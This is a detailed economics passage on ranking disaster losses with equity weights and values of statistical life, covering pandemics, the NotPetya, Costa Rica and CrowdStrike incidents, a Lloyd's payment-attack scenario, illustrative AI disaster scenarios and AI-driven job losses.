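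Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that a pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015. COVID-19 killed about 22 million over four years, which is within that range, but its deaths were distributed differently across countries. The influenza estimate puts 71 percent of deaths in low- and lower-middle-income countries and 4 percent in high-income ones, compared with 41 and 24 percent for COVID-19. Some of the gap comes from countries that changed income group. Age is probably another reason, since the 1918 influenza killed many young adults and COVID-19 mostly killed old people.

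### One death toll measured four ways

The table below applies four measures to WHO's estimate of 22.1 million deaths. It combines the two poorest groups and uses illustrative incomes of $2,000, $10,000 and $50,000. The income-scaled VSL is 100 times income, and the equal VSL is $1 million.

The age adjustment is a rough illustration because it treats deaths as proportional to the number of people aged 60 and over. If people that age make up 8, 17 and 25 percent of the three populations, dividing each group's deaths by its percentage shows how the deaths would split if all three had the same age structure.

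| Income group | Deaths | Age-adjusted deaths | Income-scaled VSL | Equal VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and lower-middle ($2,000) | 41 percent | 63 percent | 5 percent | 41 percent |
| Upper-middle ($10,000) | 35 percent | 25 percent | 21 percent | 35 percent |
| High ($50,000) | 24 percent | 12 percent | 74 percent | 24 percent |
| Total | 22.1 million | not a real toll | $36 trillion | $22 trillion |

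High-income countries bear between an eighth and three-quarters of the losses from the same pandemic, depending on which column is used to measure them. Applying equity weights with η = 1 to the income-scaled values would give the same distribution as valuing every death equally.

Unlike the other three measures, age-adjusted deaths show how dangerous the pandemic was for people of the same age in different countries. This helps in comparing health systems or predicting the effects of a disease that attacks other age groups. They are a poor measure of loss, because the adjustment subtracts some actual deaths of old people in rich countries and adds deaths in poor countries that did not happen. An analyst who thinks a young person's death is a greater loss can count years of life lost, as Madden also does.

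The choice of VSL matters more here than the choice between WHO's two estimates. With the shares for 2020 and 2021, the high-income group has 15 percent of the deaths but still 66 percent of the income-scaled value.

### A deliberate release

Natural pandemics start where a pathogen happens to reach people. *Global health 2050*, a report on reducing premature death, describes a newer risk model that simulates tens of thousands of respiratory pandemics. Each begins with a "spark", typically when a pathogen passes to humans from another animal. An attacker can choose where to start an outbreak, and could release the pathogen in several airports on the same day. To model such attacks, an analyst can keep much of the simulation of how the disease spreads, but has to replace the map of where it starts.

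How much the release site matters depends on the pathogen. If it spreads as easily as COVID-19, it will soon reach most countries, and their age structures and hospitals may affect who dies more than where the outbreak began. If it doesn't pass between people, nearly all the deaths will occur near the release site. Designers could also make a pathogen unusually dangerous for children or young adults, which would shift deaths towards countries with young populations.

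Countermeasures might arrive faster than they did in 2020, but not everywhere at once. Suppose that without a vaccine, a disease would kill the same proportion of people in every country, so that about 50 percent of deaths would be in the two poorer income groups, 33 percent in the upper-middle group and 17 percent in the high-income one. A vaccine then arrives in time to prevent half the deaths in high-income countries and none elsewhere. It prevents one death in twelve worldwide and cuts the high-income share of deaths to 9 percent. It also removes a third of the loss as measured by the income-scaled VSL, so a planner using that measure could report great progress even though most of the deaths still happened.

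Past pandemics can therefore provide a range of assumptions for an AI-assisted attack, but they can't be used to forecast one. The last row below is a hypothetical case in which a high-income country contains the outbreak.

| Assumption | Deaths in low- and lower-middle-income countries | Deaths in upper-middle-income countries | Deaths in high-income countries | High-income share of income-scaled value |
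|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 41 percent | 35 percent | 24 percent | 74 percent |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | 57 percent | 28 percent | 15 percent | 66 percent |
| Influenza, Fan and colleagues | 71 percent | 25 percent | 4 percent | 33 percent |
| Same death rate everywhere | 50 percent | 33 percent | 17 percent | 66 percent |
| Contained release in a rich city (illustrative) | 5 percent | 5 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |

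The first four rows could all describe a contagious pathogen that escapes control, and in them 41 to 71 percent of deaths occur in the poorer countries. Choosing between these rows and the last one requires judging the attacker's target and the chance of containment, and COVID-19 deaths provide almost no evidence on either.

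## Cyber disasters measured in dollars and as a share of national income

Cyber disasters cause mostly financial losses. Researchers learn the size of these losses mainly from company reports, whereas statisticians can estimate a pandemic's toll from death records. A ranking of past cyber disasters therefore depends on which victims disclose their losses.

Three events show how much it matters whether losses are measured in dollars or as a share of national income: the NotPetya malware of 2017, the ransomware attacks on Costa Rica's government in 2022, and the outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. AI caused none of them, but they are the closest thing to a record of losses from an AI-assisted attack on payment systems.

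### NotPetya inside and outside Ukraine

Hackers from Russian military intelligence planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. On June 27, 2017, they used the backdoor to release malware that encrypted computers and demanded a $300 ransom. Paying was pointless because the attackers had no way to track the decryption codes. The malware spread to multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

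Most of the evidence on costs concerns those multinationals. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, searched company filings and newspaper articles and found eight listed firms that had reported a loss, including the drug maker Merck ($670 million), FedEx ($400 million) and the shipping company Maersk ($300 million). The eight losses total about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, the firms' customers lost $7.3 billion in profits.

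Together these losses come to $9.1 billion, close to the $10 billion that most accounts give for the whole world. The match is weak confirmation, because Crosignani and colleagues excluded government agencies, hospitals, and firms in Ukraine and Russia from their list of direct victims. The White House said only "billions of dollars in damage" in its public statement (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2018).

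The usual estimate of Ukraine's loss from NotPetya is 0.5 percent of national output, or $560 million. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traced it to the Ukrainian finance minister, who called it his "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer found no method behind the estimate and thinks the true loss could be as low as $200 million.

Counts of damaged machines are not much more reliable. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, a senior official gave a "guesstimate" that the malware had compromised a tenth of government and business computers and ruined half of those. A central bank official said the malware had affected a third of the country's banks. Nine days after the attack, the government had not published a full assessment.

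### Costa Rica's tax, customs and health systems

In 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $20 million. A second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public health service, and reportedly asked for $5 million. The government refused to pay. It had to shut down the computer systems for declaring taxes and managing imports and exports, and the effects lasted until the end of June.

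CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research centre, puts the loss at about $125 million in the first 48 hours. This figure excludes losses in the weeks that followed, and it may include some trade that was only delayed, since goods held at the border for two days can still reach their buyers.

A personal blog, *Policy & Analysis*, puts the damage at 2.4 percent of national output, or about $1.7 billion. Losses at the rate of the first two days would have reached that sum in just under four weeks, so the figure is not absurd, but a blog is too weak a source to base a ranking on.

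The health service's losses are reported as numbers of patients. By June 6 it had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, 7 percent of the total, according to Q Costa Rica. The attack had hit about half of the service's 1,500 servers, and staff went back to printing paper forms.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes grounded planes and closed businesses, although they weren't caused by an attack.

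Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage. It puts direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells cloud monitoring and insurance, so it gains when companies worry about outages. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion, financial companies $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The estimate leaves out losses to smaller firms, public bodies, companies based abroad, stranded passengers and patients whose treatment was postponed.

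### How the order changes

NotPetya caused the largest dollar loss, about $10 billion worldwide, followed by the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion and the attack on Costa Rica at $125 million. The table compares each loss with the output of one affected country. The last column applies an equity weight with η = 1 and a reference income of $10,000, treating output per person as income. Output per person was roughly $86,000 in the United States, $2,600 in Ukraine and $13,000 in Costa Rica.

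| Event and country | Loss | Yearly output (rough) | Share of output | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, large US companies | $5.4 billion | $29 trillion | 0.02 percent | $0.6 billion |
| NotPetya, Ukraine only | Up to $560 million | $112 billion | 0.5 percent | $2.2 billion |
| Ransomware, Costa Rica, first 48 hours | $125 million | $69 billion | 0.2 percent | $0.1 billion |

As a share of output, NotPetya's damage in Ukraine ranks first, Costa Rica's loss second and the American loss from CrowdStrike last. The CrowdStrike loss ranks lower than it does in dollars because the American economy is over 400 times the size of Costa Rica's. Its last place is fairly certain, since it would have to be about ten times the Parametrix estimate to match Costa Rica's share. The order of the other two is uncertain. If Ukraine lost only $200 million, its share was about the same as Costa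 Rica's. The Costa Rican figure also covers just two days.

NotPetya ranks first in dollars because of losses outside Ukraine, and first as a share of output because of losses inside it. Ukraine accounts for at most 6 percent of the $10 billion loss, but its share of the equity-weighted loss would be a little over half if everyone else who bore the cost earned $50,000.

A share of national output looks like an equity weight, but it also adjusts for population. At η = 1,

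weighted loss = share of output × population × reference income

The Costa Rica attack ranks above the CrowdStrike outage by share of national income but below it by weighted loss, because Costa Rica has only about 5 million people. The share shows how hard an event hit a country and whether its government could cope alone, while the weighted loss estimates the total harm to people. The share also depends on borders. If Costa Rica merged with Mexico, the same attack would cost less than 0.01 percent of their combined output, though nobody would be better off.

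Johansmeyer concludes from Ukraine's 0.5 percent that cyberattacks can do only limited economic harm. He compares that figure with other researchers' threshold for significant losses, 0.2 to 2 percent of output, and notes that they found only two cyber catastrophes since 1998 that reached it. The worst-case loss for Ukraine was less than two days' output, or about $13 per person, so he is right that the country as a whole could manage it. But the average doesn't show how the loss was distributed. If a tenth of Ukrainians had borne all of it, each would have lost about 5 percent of a year's income. A minister's guess about one attack also can't establish an upper limit on losses from later attacks.

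### A payment system attack in 107 countries

*Systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn from major cyber attack*, a release from the London insurance market Lloyd's (2023), describes a hypothetical attack on a major financial payment system. Lloyd's built the scenario with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. The model works in three steps:

1. Project the output of 107 countries over five years without an attack.
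2. Estimate how much output each country would lose at three levels of severity. Lloyd's' *Counting the economic cost* explains that this depends on a country's e-commerce and on the productivity of its financial sector.
3. Add up the countries, then average the three severities, weighted by their probabilities.

The average world loss is $3.5 trillion over five years, with most of the damage in the first year and full recovery by the third. The mildest version costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion. Lloyd's multiplies the average loss by the probability of an attack to get an expected loss of $140 billion.

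Lloyd's does not make clear whether its expected loss of $140 billion covers one year or five. It gives the mildest attack a 3.32 percent chance of happening "in the next five years" but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16 percent chance of happening within five years. If 3.32 percent is a yearly probability, the expected loss is $140 billion a year. Otherwise, it is $28 billion a year. Lloyd's adds to the confusion by also calling the figure "average annual loss" in its glossary.

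Lloyd's defines a country's percentage loss as its five-year loss divided by its expected output over the same five years. The shares below are rough because they divide by five times each economy's 2023 output, which ignores growth.

| Economy | Five-year loss | Five times 2023 output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.1 trillion | $138 trillion | 0.8 percent |
| China | $470 billion | $89 trillion | 0.5 percent |
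| Japan | $200 billion | $21 trillion | About 1 percent |
| Africa | $42 billion | $14 trillion | 0.3 percent |

The United States, China and Japan have the three largest losses in dollars. When the losses are divided by output, Japan moves ahead of the United States, but Africa stays last. For the real events, by contrast, dividing by output moved the smaller and poorer economies to the top.

Equity weights raise Africa's loss above North America's. Output per person is about $2,000 in Africa and $80,000 in North America. With η = 1 and a reference income of $10,000, Africa's loss becomes about $210 billion, and North America's falls from $1.13 trillion to about $140 billion. Africa's weighted loss is larger because it has almost four times as many people, even though it loses a smaller share of its output.

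Africa's low share follows largely from the assumption in step 2 that countries with little e-commerce and small financial sectors depend less on payment systems. This is plausible for card payments, but it could be badly wrong where market traders rely on mobile money and few shops sell online. Lloyd's acknowledges that there are few precedents and few public databases that identify cyber risk by country.

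Lloyd's also calls the scenario an extreme outcome. Most payment companies run their own software and share few components, so one attack could hardly disable them all. Lloyd's has a financial interest in cyber risk, since its market handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums, but this caveat runs against that interest.

### Losses that nobody records

Loss data for real events come mostly from rich companies because they must keep and publish accounts. American regulators require listed firms to disclose events that could materially affect their business, and Crosignani and colleagues used these disclosures to find many of NotPetya's victims. A family bakery in Kharkiv that lost its customer records does not have to disclose the loss.

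Insurance claims also record losses, but even in rich countries they cover only part of the damage. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion. Gorelick (2024) reports that CyberCube and the insurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. A model fitted to insurance claims would therefore miss most of the loss at America's largest companies and nearly all of it among people who have no cyber insurance.

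Company accounts can include losses that a firm later recovers. The German skincare company Beiersdorf told investors that NotPetya had pushed €35 million of sales from one quarter into the next. Nobody published a comparable figure for Costa Rica's 34,677 postponed appointments. Some patients lost a day's wages and a bus fare, and a few may have learned too late that they had cancer. As an illustration, if one postponement in 1,000 led to a death, about 35 people would have died. At $1 million per death, those deaths alone would add $35 million to the $125 million.

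Companies also have ways to protect their workers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the customers of NotPetya's victims used up cash and borrowed more from their banks, which let them maintain investment and employment. Much of the $7.3 billion in recorded losses therefore probably fell on shareholders. A street vendor whose customers cannot pay has no credit line and, judging by the World Bank's work on household recovery, may have to cut back on food.

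Equity weights cannot raise a loss recorded as zero, and they can even worsen the undercount. Suppose a bank's shareholders, who each earn $50,000 a year, together lose $100 million in an outage. The outage also keeps 2 million day labourers, who each earn $2,000 a year, from working for a week. This costs them $77 million in wages, but nobody records the loss.

| | Unweighted | Weighted, η = 1 |
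|---|---|---|
| Recorded losses only | $100 million | $20 million |
| With the labourers' wages | $177 million | $405 million |

Weighting the recorded losses cuts the total by four-fifths, so the outage would rank below a flood that did $5 million of recorded damage to people with incomes of $2,000. An analyst who weighted this data out of concern for the poor would overlook 2 million poor people.

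A rough estimate of lost wages would be much better than leaving them out. An analyst can multiply the number of people unable to work by the length of the outage and their daily income, giving a range for each figure. Governments often have some of these numbers soon after an attack, as Ukraine did for its banks and Costa Rica did for its clinics. Household surveys could supply the rest if interviewers ask about lost work and missed payments while people still remember them.

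### Which victims become worth attacking

Before AI was much help to cybercriminals, they were already turning to targets in poorer countries. DW's *Ransomware* reported in 2022 that attackers had recently hit courts in the Argentine city of Córdoba, a flood monitoring system in the Indian state of Goa and Zambia's central bank. Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, a 2024 study done with CyberCube, predicted that AI would widen the gap between large firms, which could use it to strengthen their defences, and organisations with less money, which would probably become more exposed.

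The second half of that prediction fits a case from early 2026, in which an attacker with little skill used AI tools to get into devices in at least 55 countries, although one case cannot show how common such attacks are. Well-defended firms could still be hit through their suppliers. Guy Carpenter also warned that a compromised AI model could become a single point of failure for every company that uses it, much as one tax program let NotPetya into most companies operating in Ukraine.

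Cheaper attacks also change which victims are profitable. Suppose breaking into a small rural lender takes $5,000 of an expert's time and yields $1,000 on average. Criminals will leave it alone, but if AI cuts the cost to $100, the lender and thousands like it become targets. A large bank that might yield $1 million is worth attacking at either cost. The new victims would therefore be mostly small organisations, whose customers may be poor and whose losses rarely enter the data.

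Countries that depend less on computers are partly protected from cyber disasters because their shops and clinics can still work by hand. Even Maersk handled about 80 percent of its usual volume manually while it reinstalled 45,000 computers, and Costa Rica's clinics switched to paper. That protection shrinks as governments move benefits, wages and medical records onto phones, often faster than they can afford to hire people to defend the systems.

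## Ranking AI scenarios with and without weights

The ranking of several possible AI disasters can depend on how an analyst adds up the losses, even when the analyst knows who bears them, including people whose losses don't appear in company reports. The six scenarios below are illustrative and equally likely. As before, people in high-, middle- and low-income countries earn $50,000, $10,000 and $2,000 a year, and the reference income is $10,000.

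Officials already worry about events of this kind. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, says that AI is speeding up cyberattacks, and that a major one affecting payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses. (Kristalina Georgieva heads the International Monetary Fund, or IMF.)

### Three financial disasters

| Scenario | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries | Total |
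|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI and cloud outage | $90 billion | $10 billion | None | $100 billion |
| B: attack on payments and power | None | None | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| C: business disruption | None | $40 billion | None | $40 billion |

At η = 1, a dollar lost counts as 20 cents in a high-income country and as $5 in a low-income one. The weighted loss is therefore 90 × 0.2 + 10 = $28 billion for the outage and 12 × 5 = $60 billion for the attack on payments and power. The business disruption stays at $40 billion for every η because its victims earn the reference income.

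| η | A: outage | B: payments and power | C: disruption | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | $100 billion | $12 billion | $40 billion | A, C, B |
| 0.5 | $50 billion | $27 billion | $40 billion | A, C, B |
| 0.7 | $39 billion | $37 billion | $40 billion | C, A, B |
| 1 | $28 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | B, C, A |
| 1.4 | $19 billion | $114 billion | $40 billion | B, C, A |
| 2 | $14 billion | $300 billion | $40 billion | B, C, A |

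The crossover points are easy to find because the high income is five times the reference and the low income is a fifth of it. Write x for 5^η. In billions of dollars, the weighted losses are

A = 90/x + 10, B = 12x, C = 40

- A equals C when x = 3, which means η = 0.68.
- A equals B when x is about 3.19, or η = 0.72.
- B equals C when x is about 3.33, or η = 0.75.

The whole ranking of the scenarios reverses between η = 0.68 and η = 0.75. Scenario C ranks first between those values, but the three totals are within about 10 percent of each other, so the order in that range means little.

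Germany and Britain use an η of 1, and the American government used 1.4 until 2025. Both values put B first. A stays first only if η is below about 0.7. Some estimates from people's attitudes to risk are as low as 0.5, but values below 0.7 are at the bottom of the published range.

The assumption that the scenarios are equally likely affects the ranking about as much as η does. At η = 1, B stays first only if it is at least two-thirds as likely as C, and underwriters with no past event to study could easily disagree by more than that. Raising η from 1 to 1.4 nearly doubles B's weighted loss relative to C's, about the same effect as doubling the estimate of B's probability. Testing three values of η with only one set of probabilities therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

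### A smaller loss with fewer victims

The scenarios so far leave out how many people share each loss. Suppose 400 million people share the $40 billion loss in scenario C, at $100 each. In scenario D, attackers take $30 billion from 4 million people in middle-income countries, or $7,500 each. Everyone affected earns $10,000, so income weights leave both totals unchanged and C ranks above D.

The order changes once the analyst uses the exact formula for large losses instead of the weight alone.

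| Scenario | Loss per person | Unweighted | Exact, η = 1 | Exact, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: 400 million victims | 1 percent of income | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| D: 4 million victims | 75 percent of income | $30 billion | $55 billion | $120 billion |

At η = 1, D does more harm than C if fewer than about 6.5 million people share the $30 billion loss, so that each loses more than 46 percent of a year's income.

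If interest-free loans let D's victims spread the loss over ten years, D would count as only $31 billion and would rank below C again. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the attack that emptied the accounts also stopped the banks from lending.

Concentrating losses on fewer people can raise the weighted loss beyond the effect of income weights alone. The $60 billion figure for scenario B applies when each person's loss is small. If 12 million people each lose $1,000, or half a year's income, the weighted loss at η = 1 rises to $83 billion.

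### Adding deaths

An AI-assisted outbreak kills 60,000 people in high-income countries in scenario E and 150,000 people in low-income countries in scenario F. F is two and a half times as deadly, but with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of 100 times income, the deaths in E are valued at $300 billion and those in F at $30 billion.

Weighting the income-scaled values reduces this gap, and F overtakes E at an η of about 0.72. At η = 1, outbreak E counts as $60 billion and outbreak F as $150 billion, the same as if every death were valued at $1 million. The table below lists all six scenarios. In the last column, the weights apply only to money, the large losses in D use the exact formula, and every death counts as $1 million.

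| Scenario | Unweighted, income-scaled VSL | Unweighted, equal VSL | Weighted at η = 1, equal VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | $100 billion | $100 billion | $28 billion |
| B: payments and power | $12 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion |
| C: disruption | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| D: concentrated theft | $30 billion | $30 billion | $55 billion |
| E: 60,000 deaths, high-income | $300 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |
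| F: 150,000 deaths, low-income | $30 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |

Under the first method, a cloud outage that kills nobody is more than three times as bad as an outbreak that kills 150,000 people, which is a good reason not to use an income-scaled VSL without weights when comparing disasters in different countries. Giving all deaths the same value fixes this problem but leaves B in last place, because all of B's losses are monetary. Weighting the monetary losses as well moves B up to joint second and drops A from second to last.

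B and E tie only because each death is valued at $1 million. If each death counted as $2 million, both outbreaks would rank above all four financial scenarios. Income weights compare money lost by one person with money lost by another, so they can't determine how much money is equivalent to a death. An analyst who is unsure about that value can rank the outbreaks by deaths and the other scenarios by weighted dollars, in separate lists.

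### How far a weight can move a ranking

Weights can reverse the order of two losses only if the losses are fairly close in size. The limit follows from a short argument.

1. An event's weighted loss is its unweighted loss multiplied by the average weight of the dollars in it.
2. That average cannot be below the smallest weight or above the largest one.
3. Weighting can therefore change the ratio between two losses by at most the largest weight divided by the smallest, which equals

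(highest income / lowest income)^η

With incomes from $2,000 to $50,000, this limit is 25 at η = 1, about 91 at η = 1.4 and 625 at η = 2. If one loss is more than 25 times as large as another in plain dollars, no pattern of victims can reverse their order at η = 1. (A and B don't reach the limit. Weighting changes the ratio between them by a factor of about 18, because a tenth of A's loss falls on middle-income countries.)

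Compare scenario B with two much larger crashes whose losses fall entirely on high-income countries:

| Loss | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: payments and power | $12 billion | $60 billion | $114 billion | $300 billion |
| $2 trillion crash | $2 trillion | $400 billion | $210 billion | $80 billion |
| $10 trillion crash | $10 trillion | $2 trillion | $1.05 trillion | $400 billion |

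The $10 trillion crash stays first at every η in the table, and the $2 trillion crash stays first until η reaches nearly 1.6. People ranking the very largest AI catastrophes against local disasters can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over weights, but it matters much more when ranking cyberattacks and outages that each cost tens of billions of dollars.

A planner who compares expected losses should apply the limit to those losses, not to the size of each event. If the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000 for the $10 trillion crash and 1 in 100 for B, their expected losses are $1 billion and $120 million a year, a ratio of only about 8 to 1. At η = 1 the weighted figures are $200 million and $600 million, so B ranks higher, although a planner with some catastrophe aversion might still deal with the crash first.

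The limit also depends on how finely the data divide people by income. If an analyst can identify victims who earn $500 and others who earn $100,000, the limit at η = 1 rises from 25 to 200. Caps on the weights, such as Acland's, stop it from rising above 25. The limit does not apply to very deep losses, because the exact formula has no maximum at η = 1 or above.

### Jobs as a harder case

Job losses from AI are harder to rank than the scenarios above, whose victims an analyst can at least locate. Rich countries have more jobs that AI could take over, but workers in poor countries have less to fall back on, and much of what workers lose goes to employers or customers.

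Georgieva estimates that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, and in October 2026 she gave a figure of 23 percent for low-income countries, as allAfrica (2026) reports. In *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, Georgieva (2024) expected AI to make workers more productive in roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies. Melina (2024) gives a narrower estimate of the jobs that AI could endanger in an IMF article, *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*.

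The International Labour Organization's index of exposed occupations, reported by UN News (2025), covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) combines that index with detailed surveys from 50 countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) counts only jobs at risk of automation.

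| Source and measure | High-income or advanced | Low-income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgieva and allAfrica: any effect of AI | 60 percent | 23 percent | 2.6 |
| Melina: jobs AI could endanger | 33 percent | 18 percent | 1.8 |
| UN News: exposed to generative AI | 34 percent | 11 percent | 3.1 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues: exposed to generative AI | 32 percent | 15 percent | 2.1 |
| World Bank: at risk of automation | 14.2 percent | 4.5 percent (includes middle-income) | 3.2 |

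The percentages vary widely because the definitions differ, but every measure puts rich countries about two to three times higher than poor ones. According to allAfrica, Georgieva attributed the gap to slower adoption of AI in poor countries, not to greater protection. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with close to 5 percent in many low-income countries.

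But adoption is an odd explanation for the IMF's figure. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), attributes differences between countries in the share of highly exposed jobs to the kinds of work people do. A country where most people farm has low exposure even if every farmer owns a smartphone, so part of the gap would remain after AI had spread everywhere.

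#### Who can cope with losing a job

In *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation of the UNDP report, Schellekens (2025) describes a "vulnerability gap" between rich countries, which pay to retrain workers, and lower-income economies, which face job losses without the public money to soften them. He gives Viet Nam and the Philippines as examples of such lower-income economies.

Gmyrek and colleagues found a second disadvantage for poor countries. Even in low-income countries, most workers in jobs that AI could automate have an internet connection good enough for AI to replace them, while workers whom AI could help are much more likely to lack one. Poor countries could therefore lose jobs before they see much gain in productivity.

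Other evidence in the same study, however, means that standard measures probably overstate exposure in poor countries. They assume that a job involves the same tasks everywhere, but people in developing countries do far fewer analytical tasks than people with the same job title in rich ones, and those are the tasks that generative AI mainly affects. Nobody has yet combined these adjustments into an estimate of losses.

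An illustrative calculation compares 1,000 workers in a high-income country with 1,000 in a low-income one, using Melina's shares of endangered jobs. It assumes that one endangered worker in ten loses the job and spends six months without work, which is 33 people in the rich country and 18 in the poor one. The rich country replaces 60 percent of their lost wages, at a cost of about $500 for each of the 1,000 workers. The poor country pays no benefits. The weighted figures include the extra harm from deep losses and the cost of the benefits to the people who pay for them.

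| Per 1,000 workers | Lost wages, unweighted | Weighted harm, η = 1 | Weighted harm, η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income country | $825,000 | $173,000 | $93,000 |
| Low-income country | $18,000 | $125,000 | $274,000 |

In unweighted dollars, the poor country's losses are tiny compared with the rich country's. At η = 1, the harm is still greater in the rich country, because equal percentage losses count equally and more people there are out of work. The rich country's benefits reduce its harm only from $229,000 to $173,000, since somebody has to pay for them. At η = 1.4, the harm in the poor country is about three times that in the rich country.

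At η = 1, the order would also reverse if workers in the poor country took about seven and a half months to find a new job instead of six. No source here measures that difference, so it is too early to rank job losses by country with confidence.

Weights based on national average income also overstate the losses of people who earn more than the average. Gmyrek and colleagues note that the office jobs most at risk make up a disproportionate share of the good skilled jobs in poor countries. At η = 1, a clerk who earns $6,000 in a country with an average income of $2,000 should get a weight of 1.7. Using the national average would give her a weight of 5, which triples the value of every dollar she loses.

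#### Wages lost and output gained

If AI does a clerk's work for less money, the clerk loses a wage, but the employer saves money and total output may rise. Adding up lost wages as if they were destroyed property would leave out those benefits.

Cerutti and colleagues estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each region, based on its mix of jobs, how well prepared it is and whether it can get the technology, then ran the results through a model of the world economy. In their more optimistic case, output after ten years is 5.4 percent higher in the United States and 2.7 percent higher in low-income countries. If low-income countries and emerging economies other than China had only limited access to AI technology, their output would be about 1 percentage point lower than in that case.

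At the illustrative incomes, those gains are $2,700 for a person on $50,000 and $54 for a person on $2,000. With η = 1, the weighted gains are $540 and $270, so the richer person's is still larger. With η = 1.4, they are about $284 and $514, so the poorer person's is larger. The weighted gains are equal when η is about 1.2.

Neither result is a loss, even though the gap between the two incomes grows. An equity-weighted total includes each person's gains and losses but does not count a wider gap as a harm in itself. UNDP's warning is largely about that gap. Anyone who thinks inequality between countries is bad in itself needs to add a separate term for it or report the gap alongside the weighted total.

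The model has no explicit unemployment and ignores differences within countries, so it leaves out the people a study of losses should identify. AI's observed effects on jobs are still small or mixed. Georgieva says there is no apparent impact on the job market so far, although IMF research in Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 10 percent. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026), an IMF staff note, links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in exposed jobs where AI does little to help the worker.

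Georgieva called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" for the labour market. A loss that builds up over years has no single date or event probability, so it fits badly on an exceedance curve. An analyst would do better to publish job losses as a separate range, alongside the gains.

### Building the weights into a model

For sudden events, most of the extra work is in keeping information that catastrophe models usually discard. The procedure has six steps.

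1. For each simulated event, record the money lost by country and income group, together with the number of people who share each loss. Keep deaths in a separate column.
2. Estimate losses that nobody will report, such as wages lost during an outage.
3. Multiply each monetary loss by its income weight. Where people lose more than about a tenth of a year's income, use the exact formula first and then apply the weight.
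4. If the results need a single total, add the deaths at one common value in the same reference dollars.
5. Add up each event's losses, sort the events by their new totals and build the exceedance curve.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other values of η and other assumptions about where each event strikes.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose scenarios A, B and C each have a yearly probability of 1 percent, and no two can happen in the same year.

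| Yearly chance of a loss at least this large | Unweighted | Weighted first, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $100 billion (A) | $60 billion (B) |
| 2 percent | $40 billion (C) | $40 billion (C) |
| 3 percent | $12 billion (B) | $28 billion (A) |

Building the unweighted curve and then weighting each point would give $28 billion at 1 percent and $60 billion at 3 percent. That is impossible, because a loss of at least $60 billion can't be more likely than a loss of at least $28 billion. Multiplying the whole curve by 0.84, the ratio of the weighted to the unweighted average loss, gives the correct average of $1.28 billion a year but leaves A as the worst event.

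#### Testing where the losses fall

The location of an AI disaster is a guess, and a small change in that guess can change the ranking. Suppose the attack in scenario B might instead strike middle-income countries, at the same cost of $12 billion. B's average weighted loss then stays above C's only if the chance that the attack strikes low-income countries is at least 58 percent at η = 1, or at least 27 percent at η = 1.4.

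Small shares of a large loss also matter if they fall on poor people. Scenario A has no losses in low-income countries. If $2 billion of its $90 billion in high-income losses fell on low-income countries instead, perhaps because clinics there used the same cloud service, its weighted total would rise from $28 billion to about $38 billion at η = 1. At η = 1.4 it would almost double, from $19 billion to $38 billion. Misassigning 2 percent of the dollars would therefore change the total as much as a serious disagreement over η.

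Analysts should therefore spend most of their effort estimating losses to the poorest victims, where the data are worst. Moving $2 billion of losses from the United States to Germany would change almost nothing.

#### What to publish

An honest result for scenario A would have at least four parts:

- the unweighted total, $100 billion
- the weighted total, $28 billion at η = 1 with a reference income of $10,000
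- the breakdown, with 90 percent of the loss in high-income countries and 10 percent in middle-income ones
- the number of people affected, with any deaths listed separately

Without the breakdown, readers who dislike the chosen η can't calculate their own total, so they have to accept the analyst's ethics or discard the result. Even a national breakdown may not be enough. UNDP reports that women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to AI as men's, and income weights based on household or national averages would miss a difference like that.

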